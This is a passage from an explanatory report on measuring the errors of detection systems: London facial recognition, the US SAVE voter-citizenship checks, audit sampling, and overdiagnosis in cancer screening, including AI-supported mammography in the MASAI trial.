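If the stations had produced correct alerts at the same rate as the streets, 330,000 faces would have yielded about 217. The shortfall is much too large to be chance, but the counts do not show why it occurred. The railway watchlist may have been short, or may have named people who seldom use those stations. The cameras may also have missed people who were on it, which would leave no record. But each photograph added to a watchlist gives every innocent passer-by another chance of resembling someone on it, so adding people who are unlikely to appear produces more false alerts and hardly any correct ones.

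Newer figures show the same contrast. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the railway trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, with one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police's six-month pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, scanned over 470,000 faces and led to 173 arrests. The force plans to put such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). After a court rejected a legal challenge to the technology, the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gave an updated count of 12 false alerts in a year among more than three million faces.

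The police and their critics disagree more about what to count than about these numbers. The force points to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of which were of people involved in violence against women and girls. It also stresses that no false alert led to an arrest. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes. Big Brother Watch counts the three million people scanned, nearly all of whom the police had no reason to look for. It also objects that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest, as the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports.

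That last objection concerns the definition of a correct alert. The force counts an alert as correct if the person is the one on the watchlist, which includes people living under court-imposed conditions as well as suspects. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, for instance, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. PPV is 99.5% if the target condition is "on the watchlist", but the 962 arrests imply a PPV of at most about 46% if it is "someone police should arrest". The police may have good reasons to check on people they do not arrest, but readers need to know which condition a figure describes. A count of mistaken identities would also presumably leave out correctly identified people whose watchlist entries were out of date, the same problem that led Los Angeles officers to stop cars that were no longer stolen.

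Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black. The force replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Ten alerts are few, but eight out of ten has a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97%, so the imbalance is significant by the usual test unless at least 44% of the innocent people scanned were Black. That might be true in some of the places where the cameras operate, since the force sends them to areas with more crime, but it is unlikely for London as a whole. A fair comparison needs the number of people of each ethnicity who walked past. The force also cites tests by the National Physical Laboratory, which found the software balanced across ethnic groups at the thresholds that officers use.

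### SAVE: from benefit claims to voter rolls

The US government set up SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) in 1987 so that agencies could check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. Friedman and Orey (2026) explain in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* that election offices could use it in theory but rarely did, because they had to pay for each search, run searches one at a time and supply an immigration number that they seldom had. In 2025 US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that runs SAVE, dropped the fees, allowed bulk searches and connected the system to Social Security records. SAVE involves no AI, but these changes made each check nearly free, as AI often does. A USCIS official told activists that the agency had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks, according to an investigation by The Texas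 Tribune and ProPublica.

*Critics fear a midterm purge as the Trump administration promotes program* (Hanna, 2026) reports that the first 60 million of SAVE's 67 million or more voter checks identified about 24,000 potential noncitizens and some 350,000 people who appeared to have died. An early breakdown published by ProPublica shows that by August 2025 SAVE had confirmed 96.3% of voters as citizens and classed 0.04% as noncitizens. For another 3.1%, it could not find the person or needed more information. This unresolved group was more than 70 times as large as the group classed as noncitizens, so any error rate for SAVE depends heavily on whether unresolved checks count as errors.

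Checks by states and counties showed that many of the 24,000 were citizens. Texas has done the fullest review. SAVE flagged 2,724 of the state's 18 million voters in autumn 2025, and the state sent the names to counties to investigate. A year later the secretary of state announced in a press release, quoted in Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026), that 578 of them were citizens. That is 21% of flags but only one in 31,000 voters checked. The state referred 117 people to its attorney general, having said that it would refer those who had voted illegally. The 117 is therefore not a count of confirmed noncitizens, and many of the others flagged may be noncitizens who never voted.

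Local results varied widely:

| Place | Voters flagged as possible noncitizens | Result of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 12 citizens, 14 noncitizens, 58 unresolved |
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 11 or 65 citizens, depending on the source |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 33 still on the list after corrections |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 133 still on the list after corrections |

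Most of these figures come from The Texas Tribune. It reported that 11 flagged voters in Travis County had already proved their citizenship to the state's driver's licence agency. The Washington Times took the figure of 65 from a county filing that urged the federal government to stop using SAVE on voters. The sources do not explain the difference. The two Missouri lists shrank after SAVE gained access to better data. One man on Boone County's first list had registered to vote at his naturalisation ceremony, with help from the county clerk's staff.

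Even a confirmed flag may mean less than its label suggests. The Georgia State Election Board's *DHS Report* (2026) reports that the search found 2,549 "noncitizen registrants". According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Most noncitizen voters DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* (2026), most had only applied to register, and the state was holding their applications as pending while it checked their citizenship. About 150 people on the list had ever voted.

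### What the official accuracy figure measures

USCIS reported an accuracy of 98% for SAVE in 2025 and lowered its target from 99% to 97%. If 2% of the Texas flags had been wrong, there would have been about 54 errors, but the state found 578. The official figure can still be correct, because it is the share of manual checks that USCIS staff got right. Staff may check the records by hand when the automated search cannot confirm that a person is a citizen. The 98% therefore excludes the automated search's mistakes when a state acts on them before anyone makes a manual check.

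Other agencies have borrowed such figures without the qualification. The US housing department cited an error rate of 1% when it proposed using SAVE to check everyone who receives certain housing aid. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), filed by an advocacy group that opposes the proposal, traces this number to a 2017 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. There too, the 1% applied only to manual research by SAVE's staff. The auditors also found that in nearly 60% of some 14 million cases that needed further verification, the agency using SAVE never completed it, so most of those cases never went through the accurate part of the process.

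The government's main defence is that SAVE only starts an inquiry. Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division that runs it, told The Texas Tribune that the system confirms citizenship where it can and leaves the rest for states to decide. ProPublica found that states sign agreements requiring them to verify such results further and, if that fails, to contact the voter. Federal lawyers argued in court that nobody had credible evidence of states wrongly removing large numbers of citizens. Ohio must promptly cancel the registrations of people identified as noncitizens, but its secretary of state told Hanna that voters can restore theirs at once by showing proof of citizenship.

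Independent evidence partly supports this defence. The study that Nissenbaum covered, by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, concluded that SAVE does poorly as the sole judge of citizenship but is useful as a first screen. Utah used it as a first screen, starting with 71,314 voters whose citizenship was unclear from state licence records, according to FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters*. SAVE cut the list to 8,836, and state staff then cut it to 486 before anyone sent a letter. Missouri instead told counties to temporarily block flagged voters from voting while the state checked the flags. When a reporter asked whether this was a problem, Missouri's secretary of state said that was a "good point".

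A federal court blocked the expanded system in June 2026, and the Supreme Court let it resume on September 25. In *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal*, Richer (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute suggested that the system's return might be a small win for the accuracy of voter rolls. That depends on how states treat a flag, because the same 21% of wrong flags creates some extra paperwork for staff in a state like Utah but gets voters suspended in a state like Missouri.

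### Checking a sample of flags

An organisation can estimate the share of its flags that are wrong by having auditors establish the truth about a random sample of cases, preferably from records that the system did not use. If 21 of 100 sampled flags are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the whole set runs from about 14% to 30%. With 84 wrong out of 400, it narrows to between 17% and 25%. Precision depends almost entirely on sample size. A sample of 400 therefore works about as well for three million flags as for three thousand, and a state could afford to check that many before sending any letters.

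The sample has to be random. Local officials tend to notice errors about people they know, and newspapers report the most striking lists, so these cases can make a system look worse than it is. Cases that are easy to resolve can mislead in either direction. In Denton County, staff got clear answers on only 26 of the 84 flagged voters, and 12 of those 26 (46%) were citizens. Among all 84, the share of citizens could be from 14%, if every unresolved voter is a noncitizen, to 83%, if every one is a citizen. An honest auditor reports this whole range or keeps investigating until it is narrow. The county instead followed the state's instructions and removed voters who had not sent proof by the deadline, although its elections administrator suspected that most of the flagged voters were citizens.

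Auditors also need to allow time for evidence of errors to emerge. When The Texas Tribune surveyed Texas counties a few months after the search, those that had checked their lists had confirmed just over 5% of flagged voters as citizens. The state later put the figure at 21%, so an audit that closed after three months would have missed most of the errors. Of the state's 578 corrections, 506 came from passport data that SAVE had not contained at first.

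Long follow-up usually reduces the number of confirmed cases, but it can also increase it. In 2012 Florida began with a list of about 180,000 potential noncitizens and ended with 85, according to Jacobson and Sherman (2026). Utah had confirmed one noncitizen on its rolls by January 2026, and a second audit in April, which also used SAVE, found 27 and another 25 likely ones. In medicine, researchers can follow up by waiting to see whether cancers appear after a negative test, as the NHS-Galleri researchers did.

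### Looking for missed cases

Auditors can't estimate a system's sensitivity from flagged cases alone, because those don't include the cases it missed. They must also examine a sample of unflagged cases, which has to be large when misses are rare.

If auditors check n randomly chosen unflagged cases and find no misses, the 95% upper limit on the true miss rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the true miss rate is r, the probability of finding no misses is (1 − r)^n. The upper limit is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%, because a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. For small r, (1 − r)^n is close to e^(−rn), which is about 5% when rn = 3. After 300 checks with no misses, the rate is probably below 1%, and after 3,000 it is probably below 0.1%.

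Suppose a system has left a million cases unflagged and one in 10,000 of them is a miss, for a total of 100 misses. Auditors who check 1,000 cases at random have a 90% chance of finding none. Using the rule of three, they could then conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, which allows for up to 3,000 misses, thirty times the true number. They would be almost as likely to find none with 100 misses as with no misses at all, so a clean sample reveals almost nothing about whether the system has this problem. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, they would need to check 30,000 cases and find no misses. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, they would need to check around a million cases, which here means every one.

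The rule works for any event that did not occur in the sample. The railway stations had no correct alerts among 330,000 faces, so their true rate of correct alerts was probably below one in 110,000. The Metropolitan Police's cameras produced about one correct alert per 1,500 faces, so chance cannot explain the difference.

Auditors can often find more misses by using the system's own risk scores to choose which cases to check. If the scores track risk, misses are most common just below the threshold for a flag. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged cases contain 60 of the 100 misses, and the other 990,000 contain 40. Auditors who take 900 of their 1,000 cases from the top group can expect to find about five misses there, and are almost certain to find at least one.

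They then have to weight the results. Five misses in 900 cases imply about 56 in the group of 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18 to 129. If they treated the audit as a simple random sample, they would estimate five misses per 1,000, or 5,000 in the full million, which is fifty times too many.

Sampling by score helps establish a minimum number of misses but does little to establish a maximum. The other 100 audited cases come from the 990,000 with low scores and will almost certainly contain no misses. Even then, by the rule of three, there could be nearly 30,000 misses among the 990,000. These would be the system's most confident errors, such as missing a kind of tumour it never learned to recognise. To find them, auditors need evidence from outside the system: later diagnoses, complaints, a second method that works differently, or planted test cases whose true status is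 known.

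## Counting correct findings that help nobody

An audit can show that a flag was correct without showing that it helped anyone. In overdiagnosis, for example, doctors find and remove a real cancer that would have stayed too small to notice for the rest of the patient's life. Treatment cannot help such a patient, who still goes through the surgery, the radiation and the fear.

### Why a better test does not remove it

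Suppose 18 of the 90 correct flags in the 10,000-person example are for conditions that would never have caused harm. PPV is still 48%, because all 90 still count as correct, but only 72 of the 189 flags (38%) can help anyone. A perfectly specific test would eliminate the 99 false positives and raise PPV to 100%, but doctors would still treat those 18 people without benefiting them.

The third term of the error-burden formula covers these cases. With h for the share of correct flags that are overdiagnosis, it is:

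p × Se × h × harm per overdiagnosed case

The term for correct findings that help nobody grows with a test's sensitivity, while the terms for false positives and false negatives shrink as the test improves. The share h may also grow, since the cases that a more sensitive test adds are often the smallest and slowest.

Overdiagnosis can't be identified in any one patient. A follow-up biopsy usually reveals a false positive by finding no cancer, but in an overdiagnosed patient the biopsy does find cancer, and a second pathologist would agree. If the patient is well ten years after treatment, either the treatment worked or the cancer was never dangerous, and nobody can tell which. Such patients have no reason to complain, and many are grateful.

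Overdiagnosis can make a screening programme's survival rate improve even when no lives are saved. Suppose doctors diagnose a cancer in 100 people who have symptoms, and 40 of them die of it within ten years, a survival rate of 60%. Screening then adds 50 people with harmless cancers. Now 110 of 150 patients survive, or 73%, although the same 40 people die. *Less is more* (Vos and Westgeest, 2025) describes a "popularity paradox" in which screening produces more diagnoses, which make it look more valuable and so lead to more screening. Doctors do not always correct this impression. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* (Piessens, Van den Bruel and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that observed German gynaecologists advising women about mammograms. When the women asked about possible harms, none of the doctors mentioned overdiagnosis.

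### Lead time

Screening is meant to find cancers early, which also raises the number of diagnoses for a while. The *lead time* is the interval between detection by screening and the date when symptoms would otherwise have led to a diagnosis. If the patient would have died of something else before that date, the case is overdiagnosis, as *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes* explains. The same slow tumour can therefore count as early detection in a woman of 50 and overdiagnosis in a woman of 85.

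A hypothetical trial shows how to separate cancers found early from harmless ones. It has two equal groups, each with 100 cancers a year that would cause symptoms. One group is screened for five years. The screening finds each of these cancers exactly two years early and also finds 50 harmless ones.

| Total cancers diagnosed | Control group | Screened group | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 years, when screening stops | 500 | 750 | 250 |
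| After 7 years | 700 | 750 | 50 |
| After 15 years | 1,500 | 1,550 | 50 |

For two years after screening stops, the screened group has no new diagnoses, because screening has already found the cancers that would have appeared then. The control group has 200 new diagnoses in that time. That leaves 50 extra cases in the screened group that never appear in the control group, and these are the overdiagnosis.

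Comparing the number of cancers in screened and control groups measures overdiagnosis only if nobody screens the control group and researchers follow both groups for long enough. If the controls get a scan when the trial ends, the scan finds harmless cancers in them too, and the excess in the screened group understates the overdiagnosis. *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* puts the necessary follow-up at a lifetime, or at least more than two decades, and concludes that no trial of breast screening meets both conditions.

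Most researchers therefore use population trends. They project how many cancers a country would have had without screening and compare that with the number doctors diagnosed. This method depends on the projection and the lead time, which are both uncertain. For example, if more women start taking hormone therapy in the same years, breast cancer becomes more common for reasons other than screening.

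A third approach simulates how tumours start, grow and cause symptoms, unless the person dies of something else first. Modellers adjust the simulation until it reproduces the observed diagnoses, then run it again without screening. This gives an answer without decades of waiting, but with only a few years of data, a model with long lead times and few harmless cancers may fit about as well as one with short lead times and many.

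### Why estimates for breast cancer disagree

Published estimates for breast screening run from under 5% to around 50%. The invented trial can produce nearly the same range from a single set of cancers:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Whole excess at 5 years, as a share of the control group's cancers (250 / 500) | 50% |
| Harmless cancers as a share of the control group's cancers at 5 years (50 / 500) | 10% |
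| Harmless cancers as a share of cancers found by screening (50 / 750) | 7% |
| Harmless cancers as a share of the control group's cancers at 15 years (50 / 1,500) | 3% |

The 50% figure is wrong because it counts early diagnoses as overdiagnosis. The other three are correct and differ only in their denominators.

The assumed lead time matters just as much. An analyst who has only the five-year totals must subtract the early diagnoses from the excess of 250. With the true lead time of two years, 50 harmless cancers remain. An assumed lead time of one year leaves 150, and one of two and a half years leaves none.

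Estimates from real data are just as sensitive to the correction for lead time. In Sweden, the number of invasive breast cancers in women in their fifties was 69% above expectation in the seven years after screening began. *Complexities in the estimation of overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* reports that a simple correction reduces this excess to 54% and a fuller one to 39%, but describes the 39% figure as a rough approximation, not an estimate of overdiagnosis. In northern and central Italy, *Estimate of overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography after adjustment for lead time* found that correction reduced the excess in the first five years of screening from 36.2% to 4.6%.

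Gøtzsche, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009), in *Estimation of lead time and overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, object that such corrections can hide the overdiagnosis they are supposed to measure. If researchers estimate the lead time from all the extra cancers, including harmless ones, the average is too long. In the invented trial, treating all 250 extra cancers as early diagnoses implies a lead time of two and a half years, and correcting for it removes all the overdiagnosis from the estimate. The objection is sound wherever researchers estimated lead times this way. But the uncorrected figures are still misleading, because any screening that works must produce some excess at first.

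Percentages also exaggerate the disagreement. Allegretto, in *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*, describes a study of over 57,000 women in the English programme that estimated overdiagnosis at 3.7% of screen-detected cancers, or about three women per 1,000. The researchers saw "little if any overdiagnosis". Whitaker (2025), in *AI in breast cancer screening may do more harm than good*, also uses a figure of about three per 1,000, over a decade of screening, but argues that the programme does net harm. Whitaker compares those three women with one death avoided, and adds that better treatment has since reduced the number of deaths that screening can prevent. The two figures may cover different periods, but these writers seem to disagree less about the number than about whether it is acceptable. A forecaster should ask for cases per 1,000 people examined, which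 can go straight into the error-burden formula.

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea provides the clearest evidence that more examinations can create more diagnoses. No AI was involved. The country's national cancer screening programme, launched in 1999, did not cover the thyroid, but thyroid ultrasound was cheap and clinics offered it. Women often had a thyroid scan along with their breast screening, according to *Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer*.

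The annual rate of new thyroid cancers rose from 6.9 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 71.3 in 2013, as *Thyroid fine-needle aspiration biopsy positively correlates with increased diagnosis of thyroid cancer* reports. The death rate was about 0.5 per 100,000, similar to the rate in other countries with a tenth as many diagnoses. Tumours under a centimetre across rose from 6% of cases in 1962 to 43% in 2009, according to *A qualitative study of women's views on overdiagnosis and screening for thyroid cancer*.

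*Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* covers both the rise and the fall. Its rates are higher than those above, probably because its data and age adjustment are different.

| Year | New thyroid cancers per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 46.6 |
| 2012 | 115.0 |
| 2015 | 63.5 |

Deaths did not follow this pattern. A real epidemic would hardly have shrunk by 45% in three years, but the number of scans could have. Critics began arguing publicly against routine scans in early 2014, and a government-led task force advised against offering them to healthy people. The peak came in 2012, before this debate, so the debate cannot explain the whole decline.

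Comparisons within South Korea support the same explanation. Ahn and colleagues found that regions with more screening had more diagnoses, while mortality stayed low and unchanged (summarised in *A decade of thyroidology*). People with high incomes had more scans, diagnoses and surgical complications, while people with low incomes had higher mortality. Richer Koreans had fewer cases of lung cancer and stroke, and fewer deaths from them, so they were not simply sicker.

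A later study, *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, found that mortality from thyroid cancer was lowest in 2013 and then rose significantly until 2018. It raises the possibility that doctors had begun to overlook dangerous cases. The study covers 434,228 diagnosed patients, and if its rate is deaths per patient, part of the rise could also have come from doctors no longer adding harmless cancers to the total, just as survival improved when they started adding them. The number of deaths in the whole population would show whether more people were dying of the disease. Without that number, the Korean figures are strong evidence that most of the extra diagnoses did no good, but weaker evidence that cutting back on scans did no harm.

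### Lung cancer screening

Overdiagnosis is hard to measure even in trials, which should give clearer answers than national trends. Fernández‐Sáenz, de la Torre‐Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Screening for lung cancer*, reviewed trials of low-dose CT scans, a type of detailed X-ray, in people at high risk, mostly current and former smokers. They counted extra lung cancers in the screened group as overdiagnosis only if the excess persisted at least six years after the last scan, because some dangerous tumours can take about that long to cause symptoms. Only three trials that compared scans with no screening had followed people for long enough.

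Those trials had 11,273 participants. Lung cancer was 5% more common in the screened groups, equivalent to 222 extra cases per 100,000 people screened, or 7% of the cancers detected. The 95% confidence interval runs from 532 fewer cases to 1,109 more. Overdiagnosis cannot be negative, so the lower end means only that the data are compatible with no overdiagnosis. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low because of this imprecision and weaknesses in how the trials assigned people to groups. Reliably detecting a difference of 222 per 100,000 would take about 275,000 people, about 24 times as many as these trials had.

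A separate trial of 53,454 people compared CT scans with chest X-rays and found 63 extra cases per 100,000, again with an interval that includes zero. The comparison is a poor measure of the total number of harmless cancers that CT finds, since chest X-rays may find some too.

Earlier reviews gave higher figures. One put overdiagnosis at 38% of detected cancers, using trials with three to five years of follow-up, which is probably too short for diagnoses in the control groups to catch up. But another found 18% with more than ten years of follow-up, so short follow-up can't explain the whole gap. A forecast can reasonably use 222 per 100,000 as its central figure if it also includes a case about five times as high.

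### The MASAI trial

AI raises the same problem when it makes an existing programme more sensitive. The largest completed randomised test is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported on the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up.

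Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, the standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists saw the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could also display marks on suspicious areas. They made every decision to recall a woman for more tests or not.

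| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| PPV of a recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists detected 76 more cancers in the AI group, with only seven more false positives and 44% fewer readings. At 50 readings an hour, that saves about 970 hours of their time. They were told to recall women whose AI scores were in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 39% of this group.

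This is an excellent result by the standards of the earlier sections. The trial also met its main goal of showing that AI-supported reading did not lead to over 20% more *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of the last round. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening.

It is harder to tell whether the 76 extra diagnoses helped the women. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.21 fewer interval cancers (those that appeared in the two years after screening) per 1,000. That is about one fewer interval cancer for every seven extra cancers found. The reduction could be due to chance (p = 0.41), and the data are compatible with anything from about 0.7 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 to 0.3 more.

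The higher sensitivity does not show whether the extra cancers were harmful. The researchers calculated sensitivity as the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, so finding a harmless cancer counts as a success. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%.

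Of the extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Low-grade in situ cancers are the most likely to be harmless, and each group had three. Hernström and colleagues take this as a sign that AI did not add much overdiagnosis. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the control group. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, also concluded that the extra cancers suggest a benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

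But overdiagnosis would also produce small tumours that have not spread, as it did in Korea. The largest increase was in grade I invasive cancers, which usually grow slowly. The AI group had 100 and the control group had 67, and the difference of 33 makes up over 40% of the extra cancers. The most likely explanation is a mixture of earlier detection and overdiagnosis, in unknown proportions.

The trial limits how much overdiagnosis AI could have added. Including interval cancers, there were about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. The excess of 65, or 1.2 per 1,000 women, combines earlier diagnoses with any overdiagnosis that AI added, so the added overdiagnosis is probably no more than that, although the confidence interval extends to 2.2 per 1,000.

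Other programmes have seen similar increases in cancer detection with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens in Denmark after AI was introduced, and that in Germany it was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without. The MASAI result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one Swedish region, though these comparisons were not randomised and cannot show how the extra cancers would have developed if left undetected.

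### Data that would settle the question

In the trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues wrote that later screening rounds would show whether the extra detection was a one-off effect of introducing a more sensitive method. The two explanations predict different results, provided radiologists read both groups' later mammograms the same way.

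| Later result | If AI found dangerous cancers earlier | If AI found harmless cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the next round | Fewer in the AI group | Similar in both groups |
| Total cancers after many years | The excess of 65 shrinks towards zero | The excess remains |
| Large or advanced cancers in later years | Fewer in the AI group | Similar in both groups |

Comparing the total number of cancers found in each group can mislead. If radiologists find a harmless tumour in the control group two years after AI would have found it, the control group's total catches up. Matching totals would then show that AI adds no overdiagnosis to what regular screening already causes, but not that the women benefited. And if the programme adopts AI for everyone after the trial, the control group gets the same extra diagnoses one screening round later, so the totals converge whether or not the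 cancers are dangerous.

Counts of advanced cancers are better evidence, which is why NHS-Galleri used them as its main measure, but these cancers are rare. At screening, MASAI found 73 cancers of stage 2 or above in the AI group and 76 in the control group. With numbers like these, a trial would need about half a million women to reliably detect a 20% reduction.

England's EDITH trial may be large enough. It began recruiting in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Its size will help answer this question only if researchers follow a comparison group through later rounds. Whitaker would have preferred to spend the money on teaching AI to recognise tumours that need no treatment. Such a tool would reduce h directly, but testing it would mean leaving some cancers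 untreated to see what happened.

### Trivial overpayments and old warrants

The concept also applies outside medicine. Suppose software compares benefit payments with wage records and correctly finds that a claimant was once overpaid by £4. Staff spend £60 worth of time recovering the money, and the claimant spends an anxious week looking for old payslips. As with a harmless tumour, the finding is correct, more accurate software would not prevent it, and the agency can count it as another overpayment detected.

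Unlike the doctor, the official knows the stakes. Nobody can tell what a small tumour will do, but £4 is less than £60, so the agency can set a minimum amount and ignore any smaller error unless it repeats. An overpayment of £4 a week grows into a debt of £1,040 in five years, and finding it in the first month spares the claimant most of that. Finding such an error early is like catching a dangerous cancer early, and the agency can usually recognise one by checking why it occurred.

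In the second case, a camera correctly identifies a man who missed a court date ten years ago for fare-dodging and has stayed out of trouble since. The warrant is still valid. (If the court had cancelled it and nobody had updated the database, the alert would be a false positive, like the recovered cars in Los Angeles.) Police arrest him and hold him overnight, and he misses a shift at work. The arrest prevents no crime, yet it raises the system's PPV.

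The medical analogy fails in a more important way here because, unlike a harmless tumour, a breach of the rules may deserve a response even if it does no further damage. The court ordered the man to appear, and other defendants obeyed such orders. If warrants lapsed whenever someone stayed out of sight for long enough, defendants would have more reason to hide. A count of prevented harms leaves out the benefits of fairness and deterrence. An unexploited software flaw is closer to the medical case, since nobody did wrong and the repair prevents no harm.

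Medical researchers have a related dispute over the word "overdiagnosis". Piessens and colleagues report that some reserve it for conditions that would never have caused symptoms, while others include any diagnosis that has no use or does more harm than good. They also disagree about whether experts or the public should judge the harm. The broader definition suits law enforcement better because it depends on what the response achieves. By that definition, finding the old warrant is not overdiagnosis if a letter with a new court date resolves it, but it may well be if the only response is a night in a cell.

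## Weighing the harm of a false flag and setting the threshold

The harm done by a false flag also depends on the response to it. A letter asking someone to confirm a court date takes a few minutes to answer. A recall after a mammogram can mean more scans, a biopsy that causes injury, weeks of anxiety and lost wages, and it takes up staff time while other patients wait. A false accusation of fraud creates a stigma that may remain after the error is corrected. Anyone deciding when a system should act has to compare these harms with the benefit of finding a true case.

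### Physical and practical harm

Medicine has the best measurements, because researchers can follow people after doctors have cleared them. *Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging* (Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2018) reports what happened to the first 1,000 volunteers to have brain, heart and body scans for UK Biobank, a large British research project. Radiologists checked every scan without AI and reported something potentially serious in 179 people. Only 21 turned out to have a serious condition, such as a lung tumour or a bulging aorta, and the other 158 were false positives. The table covers those for whom the researchers had answers.

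| | Serious condition | False positive |
|---|---|---|
| Further imaging | 17 of 20 | 117 of 150 |
| Invasive procedure or operation | 11 of 18 | 12 of 144 |
| Effect on emotional wellbeing | 7 of 15 | 14 of 109 |
| Effect on insurance or finances | 5 of 15 | 6 of 109 |
| Effect on work or daily activities | 4 of 15 | 3 of 109 |

A false positive did less harm on average than a serious diagnosis, but false positives were so common that they accounted for half of the invasive procedures and two-thirds of the emotional effects. Correct findings also did harm. One volunteer with a serious condition, who had faced a risk of dying in surgery, felt "mugged by medical technology". The harm of treating a true case should therefore be subtracted from the benefit of finding it.

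Other tests lead to invasive procedures more often. *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Nabavizadeh, McDonnell and colleagues, 2026) studied GRAIL's cancer blood test in about 32,000 people in North America. Some of the researchers work for GRAIL. The test had a PPV of 60% and produced 114 false positives. About 46% of people with a false positive had an invasive procedure, and four had surgery, which found benign growths. Ruling out cancer took a median of 70 days, compared with 37 days to confirm it, presumably because doctors can stop looking once they find a tumour.

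Needle biopsies are generally safe, but Wang and colleagues report that 4 to 6% of open surgical breast biopsies cause an infection and 2 to 10% cause a haematoma, a pool of blood under the skin. They also cite a study of insured American women in which every 1,000 MRI scans led to about 173 more procedures and 130 more outpatient visits than the same number of mammograms.

Doctors call such a chain of tests and treatments a *cascade*. Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019), in *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, surveyed 376 American internists about cascades that began with an unexpected finding. Of these doctors, 87% had seen a cascade harm a patient, with 58% having seen financial harm and 16% physical harm. Cascades had also wasted the time and effort of 69% of the doctors. These are shares of doctors who had seen such harm at least once, so they don't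 show how often a finding leads to it. But at least once a month, 31% of the doctors saw a cascade that found nothing important, while only 15% saw a useful one.

### Anxiety after a false-positive mammogram

Two well-known studies of anxiety after false-positive mammograms seem to contradict each other. *Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammography* (Brodersen and Siersma, 2013) compared 272 Danish women who had a false positive with 864 who had a normal result and 174 who had breast cancer. Three years later, the women with false positives scored worse than those with normal results on all 12 measures, with statistically significant differences on four. *Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammograms* (Tosteson, Fryback and colleagues) reports telephone interviews with 1,226 American women. Soon after screening, those with false positives averaged 35.2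 on an anxiety scale from 20 to 80, against 32.7 for the others. A year later there was no difference, and the study detected no loss in general quality of life at either time.

The questionnaires probably explain much of the disagreement, as *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* suggests. The Danish one asked specifically about the effects of breast screening, and the American one asked about anxiety in general. A woman may dread her next mammogram without being more anxious in general. *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram* (Gram, Lund and Slenker, 1990), an older Norwegian study, found both patterns in the same women. Eighteen months after screening, 29% of women with a false positive were anxious about breast cancer, compared with 13% of women with a normal result, yet the two groups rated their quality of life the same.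 The averages also obscure a few severe cases, since 5% of the women with a false positive called it the worst experience of their lives.

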